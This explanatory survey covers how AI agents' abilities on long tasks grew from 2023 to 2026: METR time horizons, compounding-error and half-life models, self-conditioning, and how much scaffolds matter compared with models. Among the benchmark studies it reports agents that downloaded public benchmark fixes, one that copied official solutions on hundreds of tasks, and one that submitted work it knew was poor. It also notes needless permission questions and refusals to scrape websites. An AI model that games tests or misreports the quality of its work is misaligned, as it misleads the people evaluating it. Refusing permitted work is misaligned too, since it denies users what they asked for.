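OpenAI ran comparable tests on GPT-4o, its main model of 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the model completed some substeps of autonomous replication tasks but no full task in 100 trials. It also failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine learning tasks, and it solved 19% of the problems on SWE-bench with the best publicly available scaffold. It did much better on OpenAI's coding interview questions for research engineers, answering 95% of them correctly at least once in 100 attempts. Given many attempts,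 the model could often answer a self-contained question, but it couldn't carry out a long piece of work in the same field.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) measured how much human help improves an agent's results on their *AutoPenBench*, a set of 33 tasks in penetration testing, the authorised search for security weaknesses in a computer system. A fully autonomous agent completed 21% of the tasks. When a person divided the work into smaller steps and the agent carried them out one at a time, the success rate was 64%. Much of what the autonomous agent lacked was therefore the ability to plan and keep track of the whole job, which goal-directed autonomy requires.

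### Time horizons of a few minutes

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because 20% on one may be more impressive than 80% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts agents on a single scale by timing skilled humans on the same tasks. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another almost an hour. The longest tasks take eight hours or more.

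Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes. The number $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Suppose that $h$ is 3.5 minutes and $\beta$ is 1. The agent would then complete a one-hour task about 5.5% of the time, and to be 80% reliable it would need tasks of less than a minute.

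A time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent can keep running. An Auto-GPT that searches the web all night still has a horizon of minutes if it can only complete tasks that take a person minutes. The human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so an agent's horizon may be much shorter when measured in an experienced employee's time. Nearly all the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs are less tidy than this, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

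METR calculated the horizons of the early models retrospectively. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised them with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 5 to 6 minutes |

All of these estimates are uncertain. The revised estimate for the first GPT-4 plausibly ranges from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR later found a mistake in its statistical method, but its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that correcting it changed the results less for early models than for recent ones. If anything, the mistake had made weak models look slightly worse than they were. Neither the uncertainty nor the correction is large enough to raise the estimates for GPT-4 or GPT-4o from minutes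 to hours. The revised figures also show little clear progress between March 2023 and the release of GPT-4o, since the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

### What the period supported

The record of 2023 and 2024 strongly supports Bengio's claim if it means only that the loop is easy to build. Within weeks, hobbyists had agents that chose subgoals and used tools, and researchers could adapt Auto-GPT to a new environment with a few examples. The stronger claim, that it is easy to get an agent that completes hard tasks, was false for the models of the time. GPT-4 in a simple scaffold usually failed at work that takes a skilled person ten minutes. Mowshowitz was right about the short term, and these results leave open whether better models alone would be enough for agents to complete hard tasks.

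There was much less evidence on whether these agents keep pursuing a goal. The campfire agent kept working after it had finished, and users complained that Auto-GPT got distracted. Neither looks like steady pursuit of a goal. But the benchmarks only recorded whether a task was complete at the end, so when an agent failed, it was impossible to tell from the score whether it lacked the ability or had stopped working toward the goal.

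## Why did early agents break down on long tasks?

In 2023, GPT-4 could write a correct short program or a sensible search query, but it usually failed when a task needed dozens of such steps in a row. Explanations differ on whether the fault lay in the scaffold, in how the models were trained, or in something inherent to language models.

### Small errors over many steps

The simplest explanation is that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in 37% of its attempts and almost never completes 1,000. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps in 90% of its attempts.

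Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic against language models in general. One of his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023 was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its output one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. LeCun assumed that every new token has some probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, is correct 37% of the time. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

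*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and states its two assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every step, and the model never corrects itself. Suppose instead that the agent still errs at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. In the invoice example, the agent recovered from a crash because the computer reported it. Many programming errors are reported this way, but an email to the wrong customer is not, nor is a wrong figure that nothing in the environment contradicts. In LeCun's version, a wrong token doesn't have to ruin the answer either, because a model can withdraw a false statement in its next sentence.

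The arithmetic also works in the other direction. The number of steps that an agent completes with 50% probability is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. On a test of single questions, the difference between these two models would look negligible, but one can do tasks ten times as long as the other. So if compounding errors explain why the early agents failed, slightly more reliable models could improve them dramatically.

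### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's data. He assumed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Success then declines with task length in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$ and $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

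The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon is the length at which $S(t) = 0.8$, so

$$T_{80} = T_{50} \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.32\, T_{50}.$$

(As a check, three stretches at 80% each give $0.8^3 = 0.51$.) By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 of it.

Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. The wider set of estimates fits less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. In METR's 2026 estimates, the ratio is roughly 0.15 for both the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, 0.26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.10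 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas the half-life model would have put the latter at nearly four hours.

Some of the gap may come from METR's curve-fitting. METR (2026) showed that a few stray failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. Counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, and cut its 50% horizon to nine hours. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also lower the 80% horizon. But even with those attempts counted as successes, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is well below 0.32.

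Ord gave up the constant risk in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

If $k = 1$, this is the half-life model. If $k$ is less than 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. That value implies an 80% horizon of $0.32^{1/0.6} \approx 0.15$ times the 50% horizon, much closer to METR's figures. For humans, $k$ was about 0.37, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

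Compounding is a poor explanation for failure if the risk falls during a task, since an agent that has survived the first hour should then be fairly safe in the second. But the curve does not establish that the risk falls. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The risk within each task never changes, but the second hour looks almost free of risk because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks.

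*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves alone cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Suppose an agent succeeds on one-hour tasks at an overall rate of $p$. Two attempts at the same task would both succeed with probability $p^2$ if every task were an equal gamble, and with probability $p$ if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between these cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Zhao's analysis of such repeated runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data the risk seemed to rise. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified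 from the data, and the apparent rise could mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. To separate these possibilities, experimenters would have to make the same task longer without making any step harder.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They gave models a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the hundredth step is the same kind as the first.

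All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy fell during the run, whereas the simple formula assumes it stays constant.

Either the length of the record or its content could have lowered the models' accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones and varied the share of errors. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. But the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model continues text in the manner of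 what came before, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but their accuracy still fell when the record contained errors. The team also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including WebShop and the household game ALFWorld.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train "thinking" models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Perhaps the training steers a model toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. It may also have helped that the test removed earlier reasoning from the record, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which matters more. Removing old turns from the prompt helped models without this training,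 but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

The effect makes compounding worse than $p^n$, since one error raises the chance of the next. It also fits what Auto-GPT's users saw, because a scaffold that puts every failed search back into the prompt gives the model a long example of an agent that keeps searching and failing.

### What imitation leaves out

Researchers in robotics had encountered a similar problem more than a decade earlier. A program that learns to drive by copying a human gets few examples of a car near the edge of the road, because the human seldom drives there. When the program drifts slightly, it ends up in a situation that the data do not cover and makes a bigger mistake.

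Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, over a task of $T$ steps. At each of the $T$ steps, it has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of leaving familiar territory, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on, for up to $T$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most about

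$$T \times \varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 100 steps, this allows for up to 10 bad steps. With 200 steps it allows for 40.

The remedy is to train the learner on its own mistakes. In a method that Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels as well. The errors then grow in proportion to $u \varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the number of bad steps that one mistake causes if someone who knows how to recover takes over. If recovery takes three steps, the same 0.1% error rate leads to about 0.3 bad steps in a 100-step task and 0.6 in a 200-step task. The improvement depends on recovery being possible. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the growth is quadratic again.

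In a 2025 article on reinforcement learning, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that BabyAGI and Auto-GPT failed because GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating human text. In his account, the model could do individual steps but soon made a mistake, which put it in a situation unlike its training data, and it became more and more confused. Lee credits much of the later progress of agents to reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise in situations that its own actions create.

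This is probably the best single explanation. Human text does contain errors along with their corrections, which is why GPT-4 could repair a broken script at all. But in 2023 it rarely contained examples of recovering from the kind of mess an agent makes, such as twenty near-identical web searches followed by a sensible decision to stop.

### Planning and memory

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models cannot plan, so agents built on them are in trouble before any step goes wrong. His group tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle that involves moving blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the group gave the objects and actions misleading names but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 solved almost none. Changing the names would not affect a system that worked out plans from the rules.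 Kambhampati concluded that the models were recalling the outlines of familiar plans, and that asking a model to criticise its own plan would not help, because checking a plan takes the same kind of reasoning as making one.

His group's later results showed that reasoning models reduced the weakness seen in GPT-4 but did not remove it. In September 2024, the group tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. It solved fewer than a quarter of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

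It is hard to tell how much of the early agents' failure came from poor planning. In AutoPenBench, a test of finding security weaknesses, agents did three times as well when a person divided the work into steps. This may have helped by sparing the agents some of the planning, or by giving them shorter stretches in which to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues argue that people often mistake failures to carry out a plan for failures to make one. Their models had the whole plan from the start and still failed. Poor execution is therefore enough to make a long task fail, though this result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have made good plans for one.

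Limited memory probably contributed too. Auto-GPT's prompts contained only a selection of past events, which may be why the campfire agent started over after it had finished. Longer context windows help with forgetting but not with self-conditioning, and they give the model more of its own errors to read.

### What failed runs look like

Two studies went through the records of unsuccessful runs and sorted them by cause. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failures by GPT-4, in its version of November 2023, with failures by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024:

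| Cause of failure | GPT-4, 31 runs | o1, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or stopped too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 failed most often because it did not respond to evidence of its own errors. Almost none of o1's failures had this cause, and half of its failed runs ended too early instead. The samples are small, and these are shares of failures, so they don't show that o1 gave up more often overall. Both models had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback or the agent had to seek out information.

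Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, tested three popular scaffolds, each with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 34 everyday programming tasks such as extracting data from websites and handling files. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed, even though the researchers had left out tasks that no agent could do. They identified 19 causes and grouped them by phase:

- In planning, the agent divided the task badly, planned steps that it could not carry out, or repeated the same failed subtask.
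- In execution, it overlooked a tool it could have used, wrote faulty code, or ran the code without a necessary file or software package.
- In giving the answer, it lost part of the conversation because the context window was full, used the wrong format, or ran out of turns.

Many of these failures began with something trivial. In one run, an extra space in a column name caused an error. The agent tried another way of retrieving the data, which also failed, and it kept trying alternatives until it reached the turn limit. In another, the planner stopped to ask permission for a type of analysis the user had already requested. Needless questions like this, and refusals to collect data from websites, help explain why GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini with all three scaffolds. Allowing more turns improved success up to about ten turns, but hardly beyond that.

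Lu and colleagues count endless repetition as a planning failure, while the METR paper puts it in a separate category. If the METR paper's 12 cases of repetition were also counted as planning failures, planning would account for 16 of GPT-4's 31 failures instead of 4. So whether early agents failed mainly at planning depends partly on what counts as planning.

### Which faults could a better scaffold fix?

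If LeCun is right that the errors come from writing one token at a time, scaffolding can't fix them, because every program that calls an autoregressive model inherits them. Later evidence is strongly against his diagnosis. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason first, managed no more than six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176. To do that, GPT-5 must make an uncorrected error in at most about one in 10,000 steps, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it still writes one token at a time.

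Kambhampati's argument counts against only some scaffolds, such as Auto-GPT, whose prompt told the model to criticise itself. He proposed another kind, in which a language model suggests plans and a separate, reliable program checks them. This works where somebody can write such a checker. Writing one is simple for a block puzzle, but nobody has a program that can certify a plan for finding a better electricity contract.

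If the imitation account is right, the defect can be fixed, but mostly by whoever trains the model. This matters for Bengio's claim, because an imitator may answer single questions very well and still be unprepared for the consequences of its own actions. The half-life model neither supports nor contradicts this account. It sets no upper limit on an agent's horizon, since halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon, however the risk is reduced.

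Hobbyists could address the remaining faults themselves. Lu and colleagues recommend that scaffolds detect repeated errors, then either make a new plan or stop early to save money. A scaffold can also delete old turns so that the model does not imitate its own mistakes. But this is a drawback in open-ended work, because the deleted turns also record what the agent has already tried.

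## Did agents improve because of better software around the model or better models?

An agent's success rate depends on its model and its scaffold (the software around the model), and developers improved both between 2023 and 2026. Researchers can separate the two contributions by running new models in an old scaffold, or the same model in different scaffolds. The answer matters for Bengio's claim because anyone can write a scaffold, but only a few firms can train a frontier model.

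### New models in an old scaffold

Mini-SWE-agent, with its hundred-line loop and plain shell, suits the first kind of test. The SWE-bench team runs every model in it, so that differences in score come from the models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that in this scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, fixed 52.8% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% in July 2025. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was at 97%, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI.

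The scaffold changed a little over this time. The first version searched the model's text for a command, while the second uses tool calls, and the maintainers of SWE-bench warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. But this change is unlikely to explain much of the 44-point rise.

Vals AI also breaks the scores down by how long a bug would take a person to fix:

| Model, in mini-SWE-agent | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | All 500 bugs |
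|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

The gains were largest on the longest tasks, where the agents of 2023 had been weakest. Laboratories also trained these models to act, so the gains may have come from that training rather than from greater knowledge. A test with a fixed scaffold can't separate the two.

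### Leaked answers and full marks

Some of that 97% probably comes from looking up the answers. The bugs and their fixes are public on GitHub, and an agent with a shell and an internet connection can download them. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, report that in their early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models did exactly this. They discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. On the 45 hardest bugs, the models then did much worse in mini-SWE-agent than the same models had done in Vals AI's test:

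| Model | Vals AI | Liu and Han, no internet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 38 of 45 | 20 and 18 of 45 in two runs |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 31 of 45 | 17 and 18 of 45 in two runs |

Other settings, such as limits on steps and time, may also have differed, so leaks need not explain the whole gap.

The improvement is still large when the newer model has no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5, working offline and using mini-SWE-agent, fixed 37 of the same 45 bugs. GPT-5 had fixed only 12 of them in Vals AI's test, where a leak could only have raised its score. However, an offline model can still use fixes it memorised during training, and newer models may have seen more of them.

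Vals AI has also stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the best ones score too close to the maximum. SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, soon had similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The team also found many tasks with faulty grading software or hidden tests that required something the instructions never mentioned. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Without internet access, Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the remaining tasks, which leaves little room for a better model or a better scaffold to raise the score.

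### METR's check on its own scaffolds

METR's time horizons rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although its tests include too few long tasks to measure a horizon of that length accurately. METR measured most of these horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, the model advises itself before every action, then proposes several actions in parallel and rates them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better, given how much work had gone into them.

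In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 in Triframe. To allow for chance, METR used bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and METR's earlier checks with other models had not found major improvements either.

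Both products had trouble working without a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its plan, noticed that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it had been too small, but the result barely changed. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex might have done better in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for interactive work, in which a user checks in from time to time, so they may be more useful to programmers than this test suggests. But the long time horizons METR measured clearly did not depend on elaborate commercial scaffolds.

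### One model in different scaffolds

Tests of the second kind seem to support the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite results from before SWE-bench Pro was repaired, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In the standard scaffold, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the scaffold therefore changed the score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of these models.

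The broadest evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost on benchmarks for programming, web browsing, science and other work, mostly with more than one scaffold per benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, used its results for 18 models to predict each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about half of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

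Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two reasons for caution about this result. Most scaffolds on the leaderboard serve a single benchmark, so it is hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy test. Scaffolds are also usually compared with one generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. If that scaffold is weak, the others will look better than they are. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard with a statistical method designed for incomplete data like this. It found that models and scaffolds were equally likely to have made the larger overall difference. Scaffolds did seem to affect which tasks an agent completed. The analysis gave an 84% probability that results on individual tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models.

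Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled experiment and published his predictions in advance. He tested five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that writes a plan before it acts, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder of two sets of GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Some of the effect may come from the tools, because the ReAct loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds.

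In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the flag that selects the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service from 40% to 67%. The difference was four tasks out of 15. ReAct was the worst of the four scaffolds for every model tested.

Davidson and colleagues had already made a large estimate of this kind in 2023. They calculated that some techniques applied after a model's initial training, including scaffolding, helped as much as using 10 to 100 times more computing power in that training would have. Those techniques improved on very basic ways of using a model.

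### Dividing up the variance

The leaderboard scores that Zhang and colleagues use are a small worked example, from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. One column shows scores with SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs, and the other shows scores with the leaderboard's generalist scaffold.

| | SWE-agent | Generalist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 29% |
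| Mean | 57% | 23% | 40% |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, explain how to divide up such a table. Leaving aside the variation between repeated runs, the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ is

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all scores, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s mean score lies from $\mu$, and $\beta_s$ is the same for scaffold $s$. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is large if a scaffold suits some models better than others.

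In the table, $\mu$ is 40. The models' means lie 11 points above and below it, and the scaffolds' means 17 points. Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent should therefore score $40 + 11 + 17 = 68$, which it does. The other three cells fit exactly as well, so there is no interaction. The variance is the average squared distance from $\mu$:

$$\frac{28^2 + 6^2 + 6^2 + 28^2}{4} = 410 = \underbrace{17^2}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{11^2}_{\text{model}} = 289 + 121.$$

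The scaffold accounts for $289/410$, or about 70% of the variance, and the model for about 30%. (With only 50 tasks, chance could easily move each score by 5 points or more.)

These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds are in the table. If the two models were 44 points apart, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 5 are in mini-SWE-agent, and the scaffolds were still 34 points apart, the model's share would be $22^2/(22^2 + 17^2)$, or 63%. If the table instead kept Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 but replaced the generalist scaffold with one only 3 points behind SWE-agent, the model's share would be 98%.

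### Why the studies disagree

Several 2026 studies ran every model in every scaffold. The shares below are calculated from their published figures. They exclude differences between tasks and, where a study reports them separately, chance differences between runs.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 100 in programming | 3% | 88% | 9% |
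| Wang and colleagues | 5 and 5 | 107 in medicine | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 642 in programming | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Liu and Han | 4 and 3 | 445 in programming | 94% | 2% | 4% |

These results would be consistent if scaffolds matter greatly among models of one generation, while models matter more across generations. The second part fits the evidence well. The best scaffold in the survey's list got GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and mini-SWE-agent later scored far higher with newer models and much less code. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o and two models from 2025 on laboratory and simulation tasks. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the analysis explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the study used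 only two scaffolds, both simple.

The first half is only partly right. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores, so differences between the models could explain almost none of the variation in results. But Dan and colleagues also tested models of about the same age, and for two of the three, the choice of scaffold changed the score by less than 2 points. Liu and Han compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same agent. On the 45 hardest bugs, rerunning the agent changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, typically by chance. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

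The quality of the scaffolds explains more than the age of the models does. Zhang and colleagues' weakest scaffold could not retry a failed tool call, shorten a long record or check its own work. Excluding that scaffold reduces the scaffold's share of the variance from 88% to about 71%, so it is only part of the explanation. But even with their best scaffold, the three models scored only 60.5% to 65.5%, whereas Vals AI measured 76% to 78% for the same models in mini-SWE-agent. The tests differ, since Zhang and colleagues selected their tasks by difficulty and allowed only 50 steps, and leaks may have inflated Vals AI's scores. Still, all three of Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds may have held the models back.

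Dan and colleagues, and Liu and Han, used scaffolds that people already relied on for real work. Big differences between these scaffolds were rare and usually had a specific cause. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher on the hardest bugs in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

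Wang and colleagues found similar faults in medical work. On two of their four kinds of task, scaffolds differed mostly in whether the agent delivered an answer. On questions that agents answered in every scaffold, the scores were usually close. In a separate experiment, they removed individual parts of their own scaffold. Without summaries of old turns, the record of the run outgrew the available space in 67 of 72 attempts at browser tasks, and one model's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Its accuracy on questions about long patient histories fell from 88% to 76%, while its results on clinical calculations hardly changed.

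A bad scaffold can ruin a capable model's performance, but there is much less evidence that improving an already competent scaffold helps much. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and in versions without the file-editing tools or without the shell. On the hardest bugs, each scored within one task of the normal version. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold didn't significantly improve a fixed model's performance but nearly doubled its token use.

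### Do better models need less help?

If better models can make up for a poor scaffold, differences between scaffolds should shrink as models improve. The survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified fit this. Scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. But different teams reported these scores for their own systems, so the set of scaffolds differs from model to model.

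Starace predicted the same trend but did not find it. At the harder level, after he excluded the faulty runs, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues argue that such effects will persist because a model can only react to what the scaffold shows it. This is true of any model, but the scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate. In mini-SWE-agent, the model sees the full output of its commands and can decide whether to write a plan, run a test or try again. Using only a plain shell, newer models do much of the work that early scaffolds did with extra code.

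Most of the evidence that competent scaffolds are interchangeable comes from programming, where a shell gives the agent nearly everything it needs and error messages are plentiful. Liu and Han found the same on spreadsheet tasks, where scaffolds differed by no more than about 2 points, but they tested only one model. The scaffold mattered more on GAIA and in the medical tests, perhaps because web pages and long patient histories are harder to present to a model than a folder of code.

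### What a scaffold does to the bill

Scaffolds have a larger and more consistent effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of 40. In the most extreme cases on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the generalist one for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is worth roughly two years of progress in models.

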